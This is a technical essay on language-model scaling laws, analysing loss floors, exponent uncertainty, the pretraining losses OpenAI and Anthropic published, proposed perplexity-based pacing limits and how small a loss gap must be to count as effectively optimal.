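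The next example has two terms, with exponents of 0.25 and 0.10, and each starts at 0.25 nats. The last column extends the initial slope as a single power law.

| Compute (relative) | Fast term (nats) | Slow term (nats) | Gap (nats) | γ at this point | Gap predicted by a single power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.175 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.044 | 0.125 | 0.170 | 0.139 | 0.149 |
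| 1 million | 0.008 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.117 | 0.045 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.106 | 0.013 |

After a thousandfold increase in compute, the single power law is wrong by only 0.021 nats, about 1% of a typical loss. But it predicts that closing 90% of the gap takes 5.7 orders of magnitude more compute, while the sum predicts 7.3, which is about 40 times as much compute.

Researchers can rarely fit the separate terms from small runs, although doing so would be the obvious remedy. Zhao and Ren explain that power laws with similar exponents have almost the same shape over a narrow range, so a little noise can cause large extrapolation errors. Their method, designed to reduce this problem, had an average error of 5.9% on held-out models from the Pythia family and 10.2% on versions trained on deduplicated text.

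A floor behaves like a power-law term with an exponent of zero, so a fit with one power law and a constant may count most of a slow term as floor if that term barely changes over the range of the data. The fitted floor and exponent are then both too high, and closing the gap appears to need less compute than it does. The exponent could still rise if the terms themselves changed, for example through a training method with a steeper curve. Without such a change, drift in the exponent is more likely to increase the compute needed than to reduce it.

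### How far the tests reach

The table compares the largest extrapolations in these tests with those needed to close the gap. The last column converts each extrapolation into a reduction in a language model's loss gap, assuming γ is 1/6.

| Test or target | Increase in compute | Gap shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| *Skaling*, largest runs | about 10× | 1.5 |
| Li and Maddison, Chinchilla data | 50× | 1.9 |
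| *Predict before you train*, particle data | 113× | 2.2 |
| Li and Maddison, own models | 1,024× | 3.2 |
| Target: halve the gap | 64× | 2 |
| Target: close 90% of the gap | 1 million× | 10 |
| Target: close 99% of the gap | 1 trillion× | 100 |

The tested range covers one halving of the gap but not three. Closing 90% of the gap requires multiplying compute by a factor about 1,000 times as large as the one spanned by the longest successful prediction in the table. The extrapolation is even longer when measured from Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-compute comparisons, which ended at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Closing 90% of Chinchilla's remaining gap would take about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 200 million times the largest of those budgets. Losses from frontier laboratories' much larger models can fill in part of this range if they are comparable with the losses in the original fit.

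### The cost of a break

Each halving of the gap takes 64 times the compute if γ is 1/6, 256 times if it falls to 1/8, and 32 times if it rises to 1/5. If γ changes, the compute needed for three further halvings depends on its new value and on when it changes.

| When γ changes | No change (1/6) | Falls to 1/8 | Rises to 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 262,144× | 16.8 million× | 32,768× |
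| After one halving | 262,144× | 4.2 million× | 65,536× |
| After two halvings | 262,144× | 1.0 million× | 131,072× |

In the earlier example, a 10-billion-parameter model has a gap of 0.4 nats. Halving that gap three times would take 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP if the curve had no break. It would take 64 times as much compute (2.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP) if γ immediately fell to 1/8, and one-eighth as much (3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP) if it rose to 1/5.

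The developer might not notice either break for a long time. If γ fell to 1/8, ten times more compute would leave a gap of 0.300 nats instead of 0.272. With a floor of 1.8 nats, that difference is 1.3% of the total loss. After 1,000 times more compute, the gap would be 0.169 nats instead of 0.126. That difference is 2.2% of the loss, less than half the Noisy Quadratic System's typical error over the same range.

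## Reading the loss records of the largest models

Leading AI companies train with far more compute than academic researchers can afford, so their losses could show whether the fitted curves hold at larger scales. The companies disclosed little about them until November 2026, when OpenAI published the figures for 13 models. Anthropic replied with its own curve. Both companies plotted loss against time rather than compute, which limits what outsiders can calculate.

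### Disclosures before 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a longer extrapolation than any of the academic tests. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to small models, the largest of which used a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the curve to predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, and it reported that the prediction was highly accurate. This result is good evidence that one floor and one exponent can describe a carefully managed series of models over four orders of magnitude of compute. If γ is 1/6, that increase in compute shrinks the gap by a factor of 4.6, or a little over two halvings. However, OpenAI did not publish the floor or the exponent, so nobody else can calculate GPT-4's gap from the report.

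Meta gave more detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), but mostly about how to split compute between model size and training tokens. It trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters with up to 10²² FLOP each, and found that the optimal number of tokens grew with compute C as C^0.53. Extrapolating to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gave an optimal size of 402 billion parameters, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion. These fits used the parabola method, which does not estimate γ. Meta also predicted the large model's accuracy on a set of science questions by extrapolating the loss on the correct answers and converting that loss into a test score. The prediction was only slightly too low.

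The release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 started a dispute about whether larger training runs were still worthwhile. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time, but its benchmark gains were modest, and critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw diminishing returns. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, estimated that the model had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and found it slightly better at almost everything. A power law with a small exponent would also predict a modest improvement. OpenAI published no loss for GPT-4.5 at the time, so neither side could compare the model with a predicted curve.

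### The losses OpenAI published

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most AI techniques draw on the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki therefore wants developers to compare their models' log-perplexity (the loss) and to use it in shared safety standards.

The published losses are for base models. A base model has finished pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for good answers. OpenAI measured the loss of all 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

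overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists approximate losses for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The chart does not name the third model, according to Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports losses for four other models from Anthropic's reply. Faisal also gives their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

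| Model | Loss of the base model (nats per token) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Unnamed model | 0.76 | – |

At a loss of 0.99 nats, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) is 37%. At 0.76 nats, it is 47%. Chinchilla's loss on web text was higher, at almost 2 nats. But code follows stricter rules than prose, so its floor is probably lower too, and the lower loss doesn't mean that these models are closer to their floor.

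Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the losses barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. They began to fall again with GPT-5.3, were much lower by GPT-6.2, and were lower still for an internal model.

These figures allow a rough check on the GPT-4.5 dispute. The floor for this code can't be above 0.76 nats, because a model has reached that loss. GPT-4's gap was therefore at least 0.15 nats, and GPT-4.5's improvement of 0.034 nats removed at most 23% of it. If γ is 1/6, ten times the compute should have removed 32%. If Karpathy's tenfold estimate is right, the highest exponent that fits the two losses is about 0.11, which supports the critics.

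However, this result depends on the tokenizer. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so its tokens tend to be longer. If they were 3% longer on this code, GPT-4's loss would be 0.937 nats in the new units. The highest exponent that fits would then be about 0.18, and GPT-4.5 could have done as well as expected.

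### The faster fall in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss record for METR, which evaluates AI models. They fitted two connected straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This ratio is imprecise because only a few of the models were released after February 2026. METR now estimates the ratio at four to ten, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

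The steeper line cannot continue for long. Starting from 0.76 nats, it would reach 0.70 in less than five months and zero in less than five years.

A bend in loss against time is also different from a break in the exponent. Differentiating L = E + K·C^(−γ) with respect to time gives

yearly fall in loss = γ × gap × yearly growth in ln C

where C now stands for effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the savings that better algorithms and data have brought. The slope can steepen because γ has risen or because effective compute is growing faster. It can't steepen because of the gap, which only shrinks as the loss falls. If γ stayed the same and the measurements are sound, the growth rate of effective compute must have risen at least as much as the slope did. This holds whatever the floor is.

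The growth rate of effective compute inferred from the slope depends on the loss floor. If the floor is 0.5 nats, γ is 1/6 and the loss at the bend was 0.90 nats, the earlier slope corresponds to effective compute growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, and the later slope to a factor of about 10.

A factor of 1.4 is low for a company that was expanding quickly. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests this is because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of research and a stock of spare compute within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around that time as two years of research coming to fruition. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis, which any other explanation has to improve on, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

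If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Pachocki expects more rapid progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that he thinks a similar burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. There is less than a year of data after the bend, which is too little to show which of them is right.

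The bend could also come partly from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects an artifact and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artifact but does not rule it out. A small sample makes each loss less certain, but every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the losses together and could not easily create a bend. A change in the training data is a more plausible cause. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the share of code in the training mix among the things that pretraining teams adjust. A larger share would lower the loss on a code test, even if the model got no better at predicting other text.

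Evidence from outside OpenAI's record is mixed. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining in earlier years while OpenAI's stayed almost flat. Two companies measuring different text are unlikely to produce the same artifact, and a stall at OpenAI alone would explain why its bend is sharper. But two indices that combine many benchmark scores, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching acceleration.

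In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning before an answer. Improvements in that skill could raise benchmark scores with little change in the base model's loss, and the contribution of each kind of progress to OpenAI's models may have varied over the years. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, according to Techkoll.

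Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Losses on ordinary web text would help test the training-mix explanation, and losses per byte would settle the question about the tokenizer.

### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a loss curve from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he disagrees with Pachocki about using loss to limit development.

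Kaplan's main evidence is that models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in capability. GPT-4o and o3 have almost equal losses, but o3 scores 22 points higher because of RL. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points below o3 despite having a lower loss. Kaplan concludes, in a passage Faisal quotes, that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

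Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found a similar pattern in open-weight models. Among open reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture, so the choice of code may matter little for this kind of comparison.

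A rise in capability is poor evidence that a model has moved closer to the loss floor. o3 can solve problems that GPT-4o cannot, yet its base model is no better at predicting OpenAI's code. RL could also make a model more capable even if it were already near the loss floor.

Kaplan's reply also shows why outsiders cannot easily supply the missing compute figures. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Outside estimates were far higher, so anyone who used them to fit an exponent to Anthropic's curve would have got the wrong answer.

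### The same fall under five assumed floors

A hypothetical floor shows how much depends on the missing information. Suppose the loss falls from 0.90 nats, roughly the level of most OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, to the 0.76 nats of the unnamed model. The required multiple of effective compute is

((0.90 − E)/(0.76 − E))^(1/γ)

The floors in the table are assumptions, not estimates. The exponent of 1/6 comes mainly from web text and may not hold for code. The last column gives the factor by which compute must grow to lower the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 nats, about where Pachocki expects the next transformative capabilities.

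| Assumed floor (nats) | Share of the gap closed by the fall to 0.76 | Effective compute for that fall, γ = 1/6 | Effective compute for that fall, γ = 0.10 | Effective compute from 0.76 to 0.70, γ = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70% | 1,372× | about 169,000× | impossible |
| 0.60 | 47% | 43× | 537× | 17× |
| 0.50 | 35% | 13× | 74× | 4.8× |
| 0.30 | 23% | 4.9× | 14× | 2.3× |
| 0 | 16% | 2.8× | 5.4× | 1.6× |

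Depending on where the floor is, the same 0.14-nat fall could be most of the distance to it or less than a sixth. With γ at 1/6, the fall could have taken anywhere from 3 to more than 1,000 times the effective compute. A higher floor makes the fall look more impressive but leaves less room for further improvement.

Even if the compute were known, two losses couldn't identify the floor, because there are three unknowns (E, K and γ). For example, a floor of 0.50 with γ = 1/6 and a floor of 0.30 with γ = 0.10 both imply that the fall in loss took about 13 or 14 times the effective compute. An estimate needs at least three models with known compute, and preferably many more over a wide range of compute.

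Uncertainty about compute growth also makes γ uncertain. Suppose OpenAI disclosed that effective compute had grown 1,000-fold during this fall in loss. With a floor of 0.50 nats, γ would be 0.06, and closing the gap would take an extremely large amount of compute. If compute had grown only tenfold, γ would be 0.19, which is within the range of the Chinchilla fits.

### Limits based on perplexity

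Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The post lists the unknown floor and the difficulty of comparing laboratories among the proposal's four main challenges.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, consider the unknown floor a minor problem. They think it matters mainly for deciding when to slow down, and they already favour slowing down now. That is reasonable for a limit at today's loss, which would stop further progress in pretraining wherever the floor is. It works less well for a series of later limits, because the compute needed to move from one to the next depends on the floor. A step from 0.76 to 0.70 nats would take 17 times the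 effective compute with a floor of 0.60 nats, but only 1.6 times with a floor of zero. A limit set below the floor would have no effect, because no model could reach it.

Companies' losses are difficult to compare because each company tests its models on its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Comparing the slopes still requires care, because the yearly fall in loss depends on the size of the gap. If one company's test code left a gap of 0.4 nats and another's left 0.2, the same growth in effective compute would produce a slope twice as steep at the first company. The date of a bend is therefore easier to compare than its steepness.

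Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set. If it reported loss per byte and gave every model the same amount of context, this would solve much of the problem, even without an estimate of the floor. Two models tested on the same text have the same floor, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their gaps:

L₁ − L₂ = (L₁ − E) − (L₂ − E)

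The test would therefore show how many nats separate two models, but not the ratio of their remaining loss gaps, which is needed to calculate relative compute. The same difference in nats could mean that one model's gap is half the other's or 95% of it.

A shared test set would not prevent companies from artificially raising their models' measured losses. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign Z zero probability, so its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Less obvious methods include an unusual tokenizer, training data that harms prediction, or a training objective other than predicting the next token. Some of these changes could have legitimate purposes, and auditors might disagree about what counts as cheating. In each case, the measured loss would overstate the gap that could remain after a little more training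 on ordinary text.

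## Deciding how small a gap counts as effectively optimal

Whether a model is "effectively optimal" depends on the tolerance, the largest loss gap one will accept. The tolerance can be set directly, for example at 0.01 nats per token. It can also be based on how much text a judge would need to tell the model's writing from human writing, or on how much someone could lose by acting on the model's probabilities. The compute required can differ by more than ten orders of magnitude depending on the choice.

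The calculations start from a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its gap would be about 0.085 nats under Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants and 0.046 nats under the refit. Each starting gap keeps the exponent from its own fit, 0.154 or 0.178. The extra compute, in orders of magnitude, is

log₁₀(starting gap / target gap) / γ

### A share of the gap or a number of nats

If the target is to close 90% of the remaining gap, the gap left over depends on the starting model. Here it is 0.0085 nats with the published constants and 0.0046 with the refit. A developer who started from a worse model could close 90% of its gap and still have a higher loss than one who met the same target from a better model.

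Defining the threshold as a fixed number of nats avoids this problem. At a gap of 0.01 nats, the model's perplexity is 1% higher than a perfect predictor's. Reaching that gap takes 6.0 orders of magnitude more compute with the published constants and 3.7 with the refit, a difference of a factor of about 200.

The gap can also be compared with the entropy of the text. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) estimates the entropy at about 0.71 bits per byte, so a KL divergence of 0.1 bits per byte is about 14% of it. But this estimate is the lowest loss that any of the paper's models reached, which makes the best model optimal by definition. With the Chinchilla floors, a gap equal to 1% of the total loss would be 0.017 or 0.018 nats. Henighan and colleagues called image models nearly perfect at about that percentage. Reaching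 it for text would take 4.5 orders of magnitude more compute with the published constants and 2.2 with the refit.

Thresholds of 0.01 nats or 1% are arbitrary, and making either one ten times smaller adds another 5.6 to 6.5 orders of magnitude to the compute required. Small gaps per token also add up. Over a 1,000-token document, a gap of 0.01 nats per token becomes 10 nats, so the true distribution typically gives the document about 22,000 times the probability that the model does.

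### How much text a judge needs

A judge who knows both the true probabilities and the model's can treat each token in a passage as evidence of whether a person or the model wrote it. In the earlier example, writers continue "a cup of" with "coffee" half the time, but the model gives "coffee" a probability of 0.25. Each "coffee" therefore doubles the odds that a person wrote the passage. Each "water" halves them, and "tea" leaves them unchanged. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.69, −0.69 and 0 nats. Their average in human writing is 0.17 nats, which is the KL divergence for the word after "a cup of".

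This evidence adds up over a passage. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, gives the identity for sequences in which each symbol may depend on all the earlier ones. For a passage of n tokens,

average of ln(p(passage)/q(passage)) = sum of the KL divergences at each token = n × gap

A judge who starts with even odds needs ln 20, or about 3 nats, to reach odds of 20 to 1. Hence

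tokens needed ≈ 3/gap

For Chinchilla, this gives 12 tokens with the published constants and 19 with the refit. For the model trained with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it gives 35 and 65 tokens, or a few sentences. For the judge to need 1,000 tokens (about 750 words), the gap must shrink to 0.003 nats. That would take 9.4 orders of magnitude more compute than the 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP model used with the published constants, or 6.7 with the refit. Doubling the length requires halving the gap, and ten times the compute lengthens the passage by only 43% to 51%.

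Even this is a lenient standard, because at 1,000 tokens the judge has already become confident. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give a bound that applies to weaker evidence too. They consider any test that reads a human-written opening and the next k tokens. Its advantage is the difference between how often it flags the model's continuations and how often it flags human ones. On average over positions in the text,

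advantage ≤ √(k × gap / 2)

With k = 1,000 and a gap of 0.003 nats, the right side is 1.22. An advantage cannot exceed 1, so the bound places no limit on it. To keep the advantage at or below 0.1, so that a judge facing even odds is right at most 55% of the time, the gap must fall to 0.00002 nats. That takes about 24 or 19 orders of magnitude more compute.

Real judges know neither set of probabilities. Cao and Vempala prove that training on next-token loss can produce a model whose output no judge below a chosen size can tell from the training text, even though the model's loss gap is not zero. They argue that a successful judge can be used to improve the model. If a test has an advantage of α over k tokens, adjusting the model to evade it lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) nats per token. A developer could therefore train a slightly larger model and stop if the loss fell by less than that,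 without estimating the floor. The threshold is tiny in practice, at 2.5 millionths of a nat per token for an advantage of 0.1 over 1,000 tokens. The proof also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible at each size, and it covers recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind current language models.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, used the distinguishing length to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Their method, the Direct Approach, assumes that a model is competent at a task if its work cannot be distinguished from a competent human's. For example, if an expert cannot tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be able to do whatever writing such papers requires.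 A model can also be competent without being indistinguishable from humans, as when a program is very strong at Go but plays unlike any human. The method therefore estimates an upper bound on the compute.

Their judge reads until 90% sure of either answer. Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to 2.20 nats, but a judge who stops at 90% stops at the wrong answer a tenth of the time. The average net evidence is therefore 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats, and an ideal judge needs about 1.76/gap tokens. Human judges miss much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply by a slowdown factor:

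tokens a human needs ≈ slowdown × 1.76/gap

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* supplies default values. The slowdown has a median of 53 and a 70% range of about 10 to 290. The required length has an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, chosen with scientific papers in mind, which average about 5,600 tokens. Both ranges came from polls of the organisation's own staff. The middle of the length distribution is about 21,000 tokens, so the target gap is

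53 × 1.76/21,000 = 0.0044 nats

This takes 8.3 orders of magnitude more compute from the starting gap under the published constants, for a total of about 10³⁵ FLOP, or 5.7 orders of magnitude more from the starting gap under the refit, for a total of about 3 × 10³² FLOP.

This estimate depends mostly on the slowdown factor. If an ideal judge had to read 21,000 tokens, the requirement would be 19.5 or 15.4 orders of magnitude instead. The slowdown factor, which comes from a staff poll, thus removes 10 or 11 orders of magnitude, and its 70% range alone spans 8 to 10. Barnett and Besiroglu propose measuring it by having volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure of its source. In *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, Barnett suggests a rougher method, asking over what length Chinchilla's writing stays coherent. Someone who would trust it with a tweet but not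 a short blog post should choose a slowdown between 10 and 50. Barnett used this reasoning to reach a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP and a "reasonable hard upper bound" of 10⁴⁰, using 2022 algorithms.

Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI then shifted its distribution downward by multiplying the number of orders of magnitude above 10²⁵ by 5/7, which turns 10³² FLOP into 10³⁰. Combining this distribution with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI presented these figures as extrapolations, not as its authors' overall view.

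### Objections to the Direct Approach

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, calls the approach elegant but doubts the constant slowdown, because judges who knew they updated too slowly could correct for it, and real judges probably misread some evidence altogether. Sempere also points out that a model's output might look human almost everywhere but contain an occasional obvious giveaway, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. The average evidence per token would then poorly predict when a judge becomes sure.

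Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* varied the slowdown and the required length within ranges it treats as plausible, and some choices moved the median date by decades. Replacing the published Chinchilla constants with the refit made the dates earlier, which is consistent with the calculation above, where the refit lowers the requirement about 400-fold.

A reader of Barnett's post argued that if laboratories have already trained on most scientific papers, further text on other subjects might keep lowering the average loss without making the model better at science. Another reader, commenting on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, objected that Barnett was using an upper bound as a forecast. Barnett replied that the forecast was a separate judgement, centred on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

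Professional forecasters do not seem to have found the model's conclusion convincing. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* ran the model using forecasting tournament participants' estimates for some of its inputs. The model put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 53% with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts'. When asked directly for this probability, the same groups had given 3.75% and 16%.

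The loss gap is the rate at which evidence builds up in human-written text, but the judge reads text that the model wrote. In that text, the rate is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the model's distribution to the true one. The two rates are close when the distributions differ slightly everywhere, but they can be far apart when the model is badly wrong in a few places. The model's own text also drifts into contexts that the test data do not cover. Scaling laws for the loss do not predict either effect.

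### The cost of acting on the model's probabilities

A tolerance can also be a limit on regret, which is the expected utility a person loses by choosing the action that maximizes expected utility under the model's probabilities q instead of the true probabilities p. Utilities here run from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. A limit on regret is the relevant tolerance for theorems that assume near-optimal agents.

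Let a be the best action under p and b the best under q, and write u(a) and u(b) for their utilities in each possible outcome. Summing over outcomes,

regret = Σ p·(u(a) − u(b))

The model rates b at least as highly as a, so Σ q·(u(a) − u(b)) is zero or negative. Subtracting it cannot lower the total:

regret ≤ Σ (p − q)·(u(a) − u(b)) ≤ Σ |p − q|

The last step holds because the two utilities never differ by more than 1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that Σ |p − q| ≤ √(2·KL). Therefore

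regret ≤ √(2·KL)

Hutter proves this bound and credits an earlier version to Merhav and Feder. The average regret over many decisions is also at most √(2 × gap), because the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average.

The bound assumes that utilities have a limited range, that the action does not change the probabilities of the outcomes, that each decision depends only on the next token, and that decisions fall evenly across the text. A wider range of utilities raises the bound in proportion. If an outcome takes 100 tokens to describe, its KL divergence can be 100 times the gap per token. Keeping the same guarantee then requires a per-token gap 100 times smaller, which adds another 11 to 13 orders of magnitude to the compute required.

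The bound gives a very weak guarantee for the model trained with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, allowing an average regret of up to 0.41 with the published constants or 0.30 with the refit. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 requires a gap of at most 0.005 nats, and guaranteeing 0.01 requires 0.00005 nats. Because the bound is proportional to the square root of the gap, halving the guaranteed regret requires halving the gap twice, which takes about 8,300 times the compute with the published constants (91²) or 2,400 times with the refit (49²).

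A nearly even bet shows that the bound cannot be much tighter in general. Suppose a correct guess between two outcomes pays 1 and a wrong guess pays 0. The true probability of the first outcome is 50.5%, but the model puts it just below 50%. Someone who follows the model bets on the second outcome and wins 49.5% of the time instead of 50.5%, for a regret of 0.01. The KL divergence is about 0.00005 nats, and at that value the bound is also 0.01. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* reaches a similar conclusion for related bounds on the total number of errors.

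The square root comes partly from the choice of training loss. According to *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (2021), for most smooth losses, decision regret probably shrinks only as the square root of the excess loss, whereas for losses made of flat pieces it shrinks in direct proportion. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025) aims to achieve the same proportionality with specially designed smooth losses. With such a loss, halving the regret would require halving the excess loss instead of quartering it. But γ describes cross-entropy, and another loss might fall more slowly with compute.

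### The targets compared

The table gives the extra compute for each target, starting from 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Target | Required gap (nats) | Extra orders of magnitude from 0.085 nats (γ = 0.154) | Extra orders of magnitude from 0.046 nats (γ = 0.178) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap is 1% of the total loss | 0.017–0.018 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Gap is 0.01 nats | 0.01 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Close 90% of the remaining gap | 0.0085 or 0.0046 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
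| Ideal judge needs 100 tokens | 0.03 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Ideal judge needs 1,000 tokens | 0.003 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Ideal judge needs 10,000 tokens | 0.0003 | 15.9 | 12.3 |
| Direct Approach, middle values | 0.0044 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Guaranteed regret of at most 0.1 | 0.005 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Guaranteed regret of at most 0.01 | 0.00005 | 21.0 | 16.7 |

Guaranteeing a regret of 0.01 would take roughly 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁸ FLOP in total. With γ at 0.10 and the same starting gaps, the extra compute would be 12 to 15 orders of magnitude for the 1,000-token target and 30 to 32 for a regret of 0.01. All but the easiest targets are far beyond the range over which researchers have tested the scaling law.

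### Good decisions despite a large gap

A small regret bound guarantees good decisions, but decisions can also be good when the bound is large. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 90% and the model gives it 60%. The KL divergence is 0.23 nats, and the bound allows a regret of up to 0.67. Yet someone who only has to bet on the likelier outcome would still choose correctly and have zero regret. The model's error matters only if the best action changes between 60% and 90%.

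Hutter proves a second bound that takes some account of this. If L is the expected loss of the best possible decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

regret ≤ 2·KL + 2·√(L·KL)

When the best decision always succeeds, L is zero and the regret is at most twice the KL divergence. A gap of 0.005 nats then guarantees a regret of at most 0.01. Reaching that gap takes 8.0 or 5.4 orders of magnitude more compute, down from 21.0 or 16.7. The extreme requirement in the table therefore applies to decisions where even a perfect predictor often fails, like the nearly even bet.

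Much of the gap may also concern details that affect no decision, such as whether a writer prefers "big" or "large". An ideal judge would use that preference to identify the model, but it has little to do with whether the model can write a working program.

The acceptable gap can be larger still when a model gets several attempts. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks where a model produces N answers and a checker picks the best. Success depends on coverage, which fails when the true distribution gives a good answer at least N times the probability that the model gives it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities, whereas coverage depends on how often the ratio is very large. In experiments with a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence of a whole answer grew in proportion to its length, but coverage did not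 get worse with length. Coverage also sometimes got worse during training while the KL divergence steadily improved, so the model with the lowest loss was not always the best one to use.

### Errors on rare, important tokens

A small average gap can also include serious errors. A gap of 0.003 nats could mean a tiny error on every token, or no error on 999 tokens in every 1,000 and an error of 3 nats on the other one. On that token, the model would typically give the correct continuation about a twentieth of its true probability, which would be serious if the token were the name of a drug or the sign in an equation.

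Chen, Huang and colleagues analyse a simple case showing that the average loss can be only loosely connected to a model's errors. A model estimates the probability of a rare event from a dataset in which the event never occurs, and so assigns it zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, although the model is wrong only when the event happens. Whether this matters depends on what the event is, which the loss does not measure.

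Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about transformers, the networks behind current language models, in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. Under certain conditions, if a transformer predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it predicts wrongly but with very low perplexity. The theorem does not show that such sequences are common in ordinary text, so it is more a warning about judging individual answers by their perplexity than an objection to measuring the average loss.

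There is some evidence that only a small minority of tokens matter for tasks. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites measurements by Fang and colleagues, who classed about 9% of tokens in natural text as key tokens. Perplexity on those tokens correlated with task performance at about −0.96, while perplexity on the rest had almost no correlation with it. This correlation across models is a good reason to report the loss on key tokens separately, though it does not prove that only those tokens matter.

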